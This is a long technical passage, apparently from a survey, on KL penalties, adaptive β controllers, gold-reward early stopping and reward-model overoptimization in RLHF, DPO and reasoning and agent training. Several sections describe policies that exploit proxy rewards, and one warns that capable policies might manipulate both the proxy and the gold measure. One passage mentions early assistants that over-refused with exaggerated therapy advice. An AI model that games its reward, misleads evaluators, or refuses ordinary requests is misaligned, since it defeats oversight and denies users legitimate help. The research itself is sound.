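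The team set a target of 6 nats for continuing a story in vividly descriptive language and 10 nats for continuing it in a positive tone. They used 8 nats in a mock version of the positive-tone task, where a classifier trained on product reviews replaced the human judges. The policy wrote 24 tokens per response, so these targets come to 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33 nats per token, respectively. At 6 nats, the policy's responses are typically about 400 times likelier under the policy than under the reference model, and at 10 nats they are about 22,000 times likelier.

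The controller was meant to make runs with different seeds comparable. In the mock task, the team trained a small model with five seeds, aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats, and compared how quickly the reward rose with different numbers of simulated labels. Without a common divergence, one number of labels could have looked better only because its models had moved further from the original model.

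That explains why they wanted a target, but where they report the values 6 and 10, they don't explain why they chose them. Their plot for the mock task shows that higher divergence brought more reward and less natural text, which is a reason to limit divergence but doesn't determine what the limit should be.

The plot also shows that two models at the same divergence can differ a lot, so a controller that fixes the distance from the reference does not fully determine the resulting model. After 2 million samples, the trained policies earned clearly less reward than the theoretical optimum at the same KL, and further training closed most of the gap.

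### From a research tool to a software default

Other developers soon copied the rule. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which presents benchmarks and baselines for training language models with reinforcement learning, generally sets the multiplier on the error to 0.2 instead of 0.1, which cuts the coefficient's doubling time to about 18 updates. Users choose the target divergence.

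Later code, such as OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, instead sets the multiplier to the number of steps since the last adjustment divided by a constant called the horizon. If each step is one sample, β changes at the same rate per sample regardless of batch size.

In version 0.11.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* enabled the controller by default, with a starting coefficient of 0.2, a target of 6.0, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 128. Under the ratio formula, β could then change by at most 0.26% per update and would take about 270 updates, or roughly 35,000 samples, to double. That is almost the same as Ziegler's 35 updates of 1,024 samples. On a short run of 20,000 samples, the controller could raise β by at most about half, so the outcome would depend mostly on the starting coefficient.

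The default target is 6 nats, the value Ziegler's team chose for descriptive text with 24-token responses. The manual does not explain this default. A user who kept it for 500-token responses, measuring KL over the whole response, would reduce the target from 0.25 nats per token to 0.012. If response length changes during training, a constant target in nats per response becomes tighter or looser per token. The same version had a second setting, confusingly named "target_kl", with a default of 1.0, used by an optional rule for stopping the optimization loop early.

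Lambert notes that TRL 0.11.4 still had the controller and that the modern rewrite deleted it. The rewrite began as a separate, experimental trainer, which the release notes *pypi trl 0.9.3* describe as closer to OpenAI's implementation of PPO. The maintainers then retired the old trainer to make the library's interface more consistent. These software design reasons don't imply that the controller had performed badly. Hugging Face now documents a fixed coefficient with a default of 0.05.

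Other libraries still include the adaptive controller. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements Ziegler's rule and requires users to set the target and horizon. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* offers fixed and adaptive controllers, both with an initial coefficient of 0.001, but leaves the KL penalty in the reward off by default. A sample GRPO configuration in verl's *Config Explanation* sets the coefficient on the KL loss term to 0.001.

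Lambert describes the wider trend as a return to a small static β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL term. No single experiment seems to have settled the matter, but a fixed value has practical advantages. A static β is one number, whereas a controller needs a target, a speed and a starting coefficient. A developer who wants one good model rather than a fair comparison between seeds can evaluate the finished models and pick the best. Clipping also already prevents very large updates.

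An adaptive controller also pushes divergence up when it is below the target, which a developer may not want. If the policy earns a good reward at 3 nats and the target is 6, the controller keeps weakening the penalty until the policy drifts further.

Lambert also argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which weakens the case for limiting total drift. He says developers who train models to use tools now worry more about drift from the sampler, the copy of the model that wrote the training responses. That copy may be several updates old or run on software that computes slightly different probabilities. A recent method, DPPO, estimates the divergence between the sampler and the model being trained, and uses it to decide which tokens to exclude from the update. Like clipping, this restrains the size of an update but does not limit total drift.

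### Later controllers and schedules

Each step of Ziegler's rule changes the logarithm of β by an amount roughly proportional to the current error, so β reflects the sum of all past errors. This is called integral control, and it tends to overshoot because past errors still affect β after the divergence reaches its target. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller also responds directly to the current error and to how fast it is changing, which can reduce the overshoot.

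Lambert credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel with applying full PID control to the penalty multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning in 2020. The multiplier there usually weights a cost the developer wants to limit, such as the number of collisions a robot causes. A target for that cost can directly set the acceptable amount of harm, while a KL target sets only a distance between two policies.

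Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trains an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. A PID controller adjusts β to keep the average divergence from the supervised model near 0.15 per token. In a later phase, the model continues learning from unlabelled test questions, and β is used to keep the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. Zhou now measures divergence from a moving average of the model's own recent weights. Because that average follows the model, the total drift can keep growing while the measured divergence stays in range.

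Zhou calls the arrangement a safety control, and reports that without it the divergence rose above 0.4 per token and accuracy collapsed. This is evidence that some restraint kept the learning stable, but not that 0.15 is the right target, and the failure was a loss of accuracy, not harmful behaviour. The target also allows a large divergence over a whole response, since 0.15 nats per token over 200 tokens is 30 nats.

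A controller can also respond more sharply to a large error. *PowerGenie* (2026), a system for designing power-converter circuits, multiplies β by the exponential of a constant times the excess divergence and keeps β between a minimum and a maximum. With a constant of 0.1, chosen here for illustration, an excess of 6 nats would raise β by 82% in one update, compared with 2% under Ziegler's rule.

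*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) limits each update without a penalty. Before applying an update, the method predicts the KL divergence it would cause in the model's next-token probabilities. It then multiplies the update by √(budget / predicted KL), up to a chosen maximum. Because KL grows with the square of the step size, an update predicted to use four times its budget is halved.

The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, with two seeds for each setting. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test was averaged over steps 700 to 800.

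| Limit on each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No KL control, fixed relative size of weight change | 70.30% |
| Constant budget of 0.0015 nats per token | 63.43% |
| Constant budget of 0.00015 nats per token | 71.03% |
| Budget falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token | 71.47% |

The loose constant budget clearly did damage, but the other differences are small. The falling budget beat the tight constant one by 0.44 points, about two problems on a 500-problem test. Its schedule was meant to last 1,500 steps, and a standard cosine schedule would still have allowed about 0.0001 nats at step 800, so the comparison barely tests very small budgets. Zhang and colleagues note that training without KL control was also stable. They conclude that the results suggest a benefit from well-calibrated control but do not show that it is necessary or that the gradual reduction explains the gain.

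A controller can work without a KL target. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train a small model with reinforcement learning, then use the result to improve a larger one. The larger model's reward for each token is the amount by which reinforcement learning raised or lowered that token's log-probability in the small model. The scale of this reward depends on the small model's original reward and KL coefficient, which cannot be recovered from the two saved versions of the small model. A β that suits one pair of models may therefore be wrong for another, and in their tests the best fixed value differed between pairs.

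Feng and colleagues' controller raises β by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowers it by 1% when the average is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. They worry that if β is too low, the larger model will drift into text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, where the reward is mostly noise. In their runs, the average reward moved toward zero after an initial correction. This concern is similar to overoptimization, but the rule sets no limit on divergence. They judged the results by accuracy on competition mathematics.

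### What the targets were based on

| Controller | Measured from | Target | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | previous policy | 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03 per action | compared by robotics score |
| Ziegler and colleagues | reference | 6, 8 or 10 nats per response | none given with the numbers |
| Hugging Face, TRL 0.11.0 | reference | 6.0 | unexplained default |
| *Beyond Importance Sampling* | previous policy | 0.02 | stated as a default |
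| Zhou | supervised model, then a moving average | 0.15 per token | none given with the number |
| Zhang and colleagues | current policy | 0.00002 to 0.0015 nats per token | compared by mathematics accuracy |

Schulman's and Zhang's teams each compared several targets by how well the policy did its task. No team in the table calculated a target from a tolerable amount of harm or chose one by measuring harmful outputs. Ziegler's team wanted to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. That aim would justify a target if someone had measured the divergence at which the reward model stopped being valid, but the team used the controller to make runs comparable.

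### Whether a controller can enforce a limit

A controller of this kind does not guarantee that training stays within the budget, even if the budget is well founded. It measures the divergence after each update and changes β for the next one, so it responds only after the divergence has exceeded the budget. Schulman and colleagues saw occasional updates that missed the target by a wide margin, although they found that β, which could double at every step, soon adjusted.

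Ziegler's rule reacts much more slowly. Raising β tenfold takes at least 116 updates, whether the divergence is 20% over the target or 100 times the target. The rule caps each change in β because batch estimates of KL are noisy, and without a cap, a few unusual samples could change β sharply. The cap also slows the response to real jumps in divergence.

The start of training adds to the problem because the policy begins at the reference, where the divergence is zero. The rule therefore lowers β by 2% per update until the divergence comes within 20% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to about 13% of its starting value, so the penalty is weak as the policy approaches the target. Restoring the original β takes about another 100 updates at the maximum rate of 2% per update, and the divergence may go well past the target in the meantime. How much this matters depends on the starting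 coefficient and on how fast the policy learns.

Overshooting would matter if the budget was set to limit harm. In the three-response example, a budget of about 0.06 nats kept the harmful response C to 5% of outputs. At twice that divergence, the optimal policy would produce C about 7.5% of the time.

The controller adjusts β using only the average divergence over prompts, so it can leave β unchanged while the policy moves very far on a few of them. If β has a ceiling, as in *Beyond Importance Sampling* and *PowerGenie*, the controller can do nothing more to reduce the divergence once β reaches it.

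A hard limit needs a rule that blocks any update that would exceed it, as TRPO tries to do. Among the recent methods, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest because it shrinks an update before applying it. But it relies on a prediction that they say can differ from the real change, and it limits each update separately, not the total drift. To cap total drift, a developer could measure the divergence from the reference after every update, separately for each prompt in a test set, and undo any update that took the divergence on any prompt over the limit. This would require extra computation, and the cap would hold only for those prompts, and only as accurately as the divergence could be estimated from samples.

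## Stopping when a held-out gold reward peaks

Most of the targets in the previous section weren't based on measurements. One way to measure a target is to find how far a model can move from the reference before its responses get worse. Training maximizes a proxy reward, usually a reward model's output. The developer keeps a gold reward, a more trusted score such as human judgment, out of the policy's training. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the policy), scores each one's responses with the gold reward, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. That checkpoint's divergence from the reference then serves as a budget, at least for that reward model.

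Typically both rewards rise until overoptimization sets in, when only the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Human judges and a second reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judgments as the gold measure. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, using different KL coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. The paper includes samples from a policy with a KL of 250.

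Stiennon and colleagues use a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training. Their experiment shows what happens when the penalty is too weak to do the second. When they instead optimized ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models, so a budget measured for one proxy doesn't apply to another.

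Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect at every checkpoint. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried a cheaper substitute on the assistant trained with the 0.001 coefficient discussed earlier. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Larger reward models were more robust.

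This method detects a gap between the scores, but a developer still has to decide how wide a gap is acceptable. It also can't detect mistakes that both reward models share, and two models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices probably share many. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. They consider direct comparisons of checkpoints by crowdworkers more rigorous. When they ran these comparisons for later models, the ratings improved during training but didn't match the reward models' predictions.

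### A fitted curve for the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. This let them take far more measurements. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

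Next, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They scored the results with the gold model, shifting its scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaling them to a variance of 1.

For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward well:

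R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

KL grows roughly quadratically, so its square root behaves like a distance. Bai and colleagues had already found that reward rises almost in a straight line with √KL for much of training. For best-of-n, the fitted form was R(d) = d·(a − b·d), where R is the gold reward and d is √KL. A larger a means more gold reward at any given distance, and a larger b means the gains fade sooner.

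Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for high noise. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, each extra unit of proxy reward brings half a unit of gold reward. Some of the effort is wasted, but the gold reward never falls, and they link this loss to a.

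"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and links it to the coefficient *b*. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. In the experiments, *b* shrank as the proxy reward model grew, while under reinforcement learning the coefficient *a* had the same value for proxies of every size. More preference data also reduced overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

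The authors chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### Where the peak falls

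To find the peak, differentiate R(d) and set the result to zero:

a − b·ln d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The divergence at the peak is the square of d*, and the gold reward there is b·d*. With illustrative values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, d* is about 5.3, so the peak is near 28 nats with a gold reward of 1.59. Raising b by one sixth, to 0.35, moves the peak to about 13 nats and lowers the reward to 1.27. This cuts the divergence budget by more than half, which is a problem if the developer has estimated b from noisy data.

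The curve is also quite flat around its peak. At c times the peak distance, the formula gives c·(1 − ln c) times the peak reward, for any a and b. The table applies this to the 28-nat case.

| Divergence | Share of the peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| 7 nats | 85% |
| 14 nats | 95% |
| 28 nats | 100% |
| 56 nats | 92% |
| 112 nats | 61% |
| 207 nats | 0% |

A developer who wants to limit drift could stop at a quarter of the peak divergence and keep about 85% of the gain in average quality. Continuing to the peak quadruples the divergence for the last 15%. The curve is also flat near the peak, which makes mistakes hard to notice. Using a budget of 28 nats when the true peak was at 13 would lose only about 9% of the gain.

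Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a better position, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. They saw a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. If this held more widely, a developer could locate the peak with a small policy and use the same KL budget for a large one, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are weak evidence for this.

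The budget also applies only to the optimization method used to measure it, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward.

### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its coefficient. At any given divergence, runs with a penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without one. This fits the theory, since optimizing the penalized objective maximizes proxy reward for a given divergence. But gold reward depended only on divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping the run early. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they left it out of their other experiments.

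If this finding is general, β affects the gold reward only through the divergence at which the run settles. Sweeping β and choosing a stopping point would then be two ways to search the same curve of gold reward against divergence. Early stopping would take much less compute, because one run supplies all the checkpoints, while each β needs its own run. A penalty would still have a practical advantage, since a run with a strong enough β settles even if nobody monitors it.

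Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size. PPO restrains each update, which also slows the growth of total divergence, even when β is zero. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

Later evidence is compatible with the finding that a KL penalty is equivalent to early stopping, but doesn't confirm it. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to compare models with their starting versions throughout training. With plain PPO, the win rate fell late in the run. A KL penalty prevented the decline but limited the gains, as early stopping would. However, they plotted win rates over the course of training, and testing the equivalence would require comparing policies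 at the same divergence.

### Overoptimization in DPO and related methods

Models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) also get worse with too much training, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

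For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. In runs with a low β, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined as divergence kept growing. A developer who trained for the usual full pass and compared only the finished models would have missed the best checkpoints.

IPO was less prone to this, and its 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization. The difference may come from the loss. The DPO loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, whereas the IPO loss, (β·gap − 1)², is lowest when the gap is exactly 1/β nats and rises beyond that. IPO's β therefore sets a target gap for each pair, but it doesn't cap the KL.

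Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula to their win rates and got half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which has the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as Gao's formula did. Their data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't favour the logarithm in Gao's formula over the quadratic in √KL.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao's experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao's finding about policy size, because a DPO model is in effect its own reward model. Making it larger improves the reward as well as the policy, and larger reward models were more robust in Gao's experiments.

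Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy at ranking preference pairs had a clear relationship with win rate. Finding the peak therefore required an outside judge, since the training curves could not reliably show when it was near.

### Stopping with fewer gold labels, or none

Several recent methods aim to prevent overoptimization more cheaply, though most of them still need gold labels at some point.

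One approach is to retrain the proxy reward model on new preference labels as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds, each time labeling responses from the latest policy. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and for most variants the gains faded after the third. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, but policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

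Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit from such rounds. If a and b stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the gold reward. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would add 2.2 to a peak of 1.59, and the best total divergence would be 16 times larger. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. Iterated training also uses more gold labels, because every round needs a fresh batch.

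*EvalStop* (2026) automates the stopping decision for platforms that run many training jobs at once. It monitors scores on downstream evaluations and ends runs that appear to be overoptimizing. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were in fact overoptimizing, and it reduced wasted compute by 22%. It did better than stopping every run at a fixed point or stopping when the loss plateaued. It has not yet been validated on records of real training runs, and it depends on well-chosen evaluations.

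*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that needs gold scores only once. It tunes methods such as best-of-n, which select among responses when the model is in use, and doesn't control training. One of these methods, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy rewards. Gold reward peaks at the setting where proxy and gold rewards have zero covariance over the selected responses, because favouring the proxy more strongly no longer increases the gold reward. The same condition gives the best β for the penalized optimum.

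HedgeTune finds the point where the gold reward peaks from a stored set of responses that have both proxy and gold scores. When the proxy consistently disagreed with the gold reward, it was best to leave the reference policy unchanged. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) also found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that soft selection reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

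Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would make any such search easier, but it is too general. They claim that under best-of-n and similar methods, the average gold reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases, whatever the gold reward is. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000.

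The gold score for a single prompt can fall and then rise again as n grows, though averages over many prompts may seldom do so. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n selected for a riddle about what is full of holes but holds water. At n = 10 it selected a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a tornado, at −0.34, and at n = 30,000 a pothole, at 0.55. A budget set at the peak of the average gold score can be far from the best stopping point for a particular prompt.

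Some signals need no gold labels during training. Miao and colleagues measure what they call energy loss in the policy's last layer. It is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all the models they tested, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking. They subtract any change in it from the reward as a penalty during training, but a developer could presumably also use it to decide when to stop.

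On Llama 3, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers in 59% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and those of a model trained with a KL penalty in 11%. The gap was smaller on harmlessness prompts (46% to 21%) and almost disappeared on Mistral (36% to 34%).

An earlier paper from the same group, *InfoRM* (2024), found that overoptimized responses show up as outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) quantifies this as the share of the policy's responses that would be very unusual for the starting model, for example at a significance level of 1%. Like KL, this share measures distance from the starting model, so an unusually good answer could also count as an outlier. Such signals reduce the number of labels needed during a run, but someone first has to check that they track quality by comparing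 them with trusted judgments. In the energy-loss study, those judgments came mostly from GPT-4.

### Whether the peak is a safety criterion

Gao and colleagues present their work partly as a way to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned reward. The peak of a gold reward is a better basis for deciding when to stop than a KL coefficient copied from earlier work. Whether stopping there limits harm depends on what the gold reward measures.

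A gold reward is usually a proxy too. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their study, because treating the gold model as the truth leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Labelers may choose answers that only appear to meet their intentions. In the 2019 summarization experiments, labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so a gold score from the same labelers would have kept rising as the copying increased.

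Like the InstructGPT ratings, the gold reward is an average, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a policy gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 responses, and the gold model scores it 10 standard deviations below the rest. That lowers the average by only 0.001, far too little to move a peak of around 1.5.

Even a common harm can remain when training stops at the peak. In the three-response example from the first section, training on the proxy makes the harmful response C more likely. The table shows where the average gold reward peaks for three possible gold scores of C, when A scores 0 and B scores 1.

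| Gold score of C | β at the peak | Share of responses that are C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 27% |
| −1 | 2.2 | 3.6% |
| −10 | no training | 1% |

If the gold model scores C at 0, as it would a response that is only unhelpful, stopping at the peak raises C from 1% of responses to 27%. Stopping there prevents any increase in C only if the score is severe enough. The developer therefore has to build a judgment of how bad C is into the gold reward beforehand, because the stopping rule can't supply one.

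Bai and colleagues noted that it might be better to penalize bad behaviour more heavily to improve the worst outputs, but they used the plain preference score for simplicity. They also found that early policies had pushed their harmlessness scores to the upper tail of the training data while helpfulness still had room to improve. These policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. No single stopping point would have suited both goals, and the team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead.

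Gao and colleagues also don't expect their results to capture policies that actively manipulate the proxy, because their models weren't capable enough to do it. They warn that the fitted curves may break down for models that are. If a policy could also mislead the gold measure, the gold reward would keep rising, and no peak would appear to show when to stop. Even without manipulation, heavy-tailed errors in the proxy (covered later) can make a small divergence misleading.

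Despite these objections, a gold reward provides evidence from outside the training loop, which the KL divergence can't do and, as Rafailov's results show, neither can the training loss. A falling gold reward is a sound reason to stop, but a rising one is weak evidence of safety, particularly for harms that the gold measure wasn't designed to detect.

A developer could also apply this procedure to the rate of harmful answers on adversarial prompts, stopping when it reached a stated limit even if average quality was still improving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends that developers evaluate the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The studies above used average preference or quality to set their stopping points and tune their methods, and none stopped at a limit on harm.

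## Removing the penalty in reasoning and agent training

A gold reward is useful because a reward model can be wrong in ways that training exploits. This risk seems smaller when the reward comes from a unit test or a known answer. Many developers who train on such verifiable rewards have weakened or removed the KL penalty.

### From 0.04 to zero

The change is easy to follow at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions with β at 0.04, but doesn't explain that value. The reward still came from a reward model, though one trained on labels from an answer check.

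*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of 0.001, forty times smaller. For R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, the team replaced the reward model with rules that compare final answers, run code against tests and check the format. They had seen policies hack neural reward models in large runs. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew to thousands of tokens.

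The R1 team doesn't explain the value of 0.001 either, but an appendix explains two related choices. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses accumulate larger penalties, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. The team also expected thousands of training steps to move the policy far from its starting point, so they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

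A right-or-wrong reward makes it easy to see how weak these coefficients are. Suppose the reference solves a problem with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy's success rate, μ, then satisfies

ln[μ/(1 − μ)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + 1/β

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests replacing β with the target success rate, which is easier to interpret. On a single problem, a β of about 0.34 would be enough to raise the success rate from 15.6% to 77.9%. With β = 0.04 and the same starting rate, the optimal policy would fail about once in 13 billion attempts. Neither of DeepSeek's coefficients would noticeably limit accuracy at the optimum, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards weakens their effect further.

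GRPO's penalty is also weak during training. When a response has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty's pull back toward the reference is at most 1 before multiplication by β, as shown earlier. At β = 0.001, that pull is at most 0.001, while the push toward a correct answer is 1 when half the group is correct. The penalty is strong only when a response has become far less likely. With the same β, the pull is about 1 when the response has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability. Lowering β from 0.001 to zero therefore removes very little restraint on responses that training has made more likely.

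Yu and colleagues removed the KL penalty in 2025 in DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO. They argued that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. As Dymetman summarizes the argument, the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for this kind of training. Liu and colleagues describe the aim of removing it as better performance.

*F-GRPO* (2026) drops the KL penalty, citing DAPO. It also reports control runs with β set to 0.001 and 0.01, in which the smaller value did better. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that reason with tools, sets β to 0 and relies on clipping to keep the policy from moving too far from the reference policy, although clipping limits only individual updates.

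Other recipes keep a small penalty. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) starts with a coefficient of 0.0001 for mathematics, and *SCRIBES* (2025) uses 0.001 to train models that write data-extraction scripts. The SCRIBES formula measures divergence from an "old" policy, so it is unclear whether the penalty limits total drift or the change in a single update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) takes its coefficient of 0.02 from an earlier DeepSeek theorem prover. It reports that the earlier recipe's learning rate was unstable and uses a lower one, but keeps the KL coefficient.

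### Agents and drift from the sampler

An agent works over many turns, for example by running commands in a terminal and reading the results. Lambert reports that the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for such models. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no penalty and no reference policy. Removing the reference policy also avoids the computation of running a second model. However, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) cites a 2025 Kimi report as an example of a large run that still uses KL, so accounts of the Kimi models conflict. For V3.2, DeepSeek instead varied the strength of the penalty by domain.

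The clearest comparison comes from TMax, a 2026 recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped develop. The team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Training was stable when episodes had fewer than five assistant turns and became increasingly unstable beyond ten. The team attributes this instability to the trained model drifting from the sampler, which is harder to avoid in long episodes. A penalty on distance from the original model doesn't directly address this drift.

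DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization; Qi et al., 2026), mentioned earlier, limits drift from the sampler. Ordinary clipping uses the ratio of a token's probability under the model in training to its probability under the sampler. For rare tokens, this ratio can be very large even when the two models barely differ. DPPO instead uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities, called binary total variation, and excludes tokens for which this difference is too large.

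Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 and another's from 0.5 to 0.7. The ratios are 10 and 1.4, so clipping at 20% would stop both updates. The differences are 0.0009 and 0.2, so DPPO with a threshold of 0.1 would exclude only the second. The DPPO threshold avoids discarding useful updates to rare tokens, but it lets an unlikely token become ten times likelier.

| Recipe | Training task | β | Basis for the value |
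|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | mathematics | 0.04 | none given with the value |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | reasoning, then general use | 0.001 | none given with the value |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | formal proofs | 0.02 | earlier recipe |
| *Segment Policy Optimization* | mathematics | 0.0001 at the start | none given with the value |
| *SCRIBES* | data extraction | 0.001 | none given with the value |
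| *F-GRPO* | mathematics and logic | 0 | follows DAPO |
| *DeepTool* | tool use | 0 | none given with the value |
| GLM-5 | agents | 0 | faster improvement |
| TMax | terminal agents | 0 | more reward than with a small penalty |

### References that move

Some developers keep the penalty but update the reference as the policy changes. R1 resets its reference every 400 steps, and ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, also does so periodically. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty, and its results suggest that the KL term still helps prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also update the reference during training, and report scores up to six percentage points higher than DAPO's on AIME problems.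 Their method also changes the clipping and the weighting of old samples, so the gain may not come from the KL term.

Zhang and Ba replace sudden resets of the reference with an exponential moving average. At each update, the reference's new weights are η times its old weights plus (1 − η) times the policy's current weights, where η is slightly below 1. They recommend setting η to 0.99 and updating the reference every ten steps. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the moving reference raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.8%.

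In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The moving reference raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Computing the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens at each position, instead of estimating it from the sampled token alone, raised accuracy further to about 42%. An older method with a moving reference reached only 10.6%. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty on the whole response, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all later tokens.

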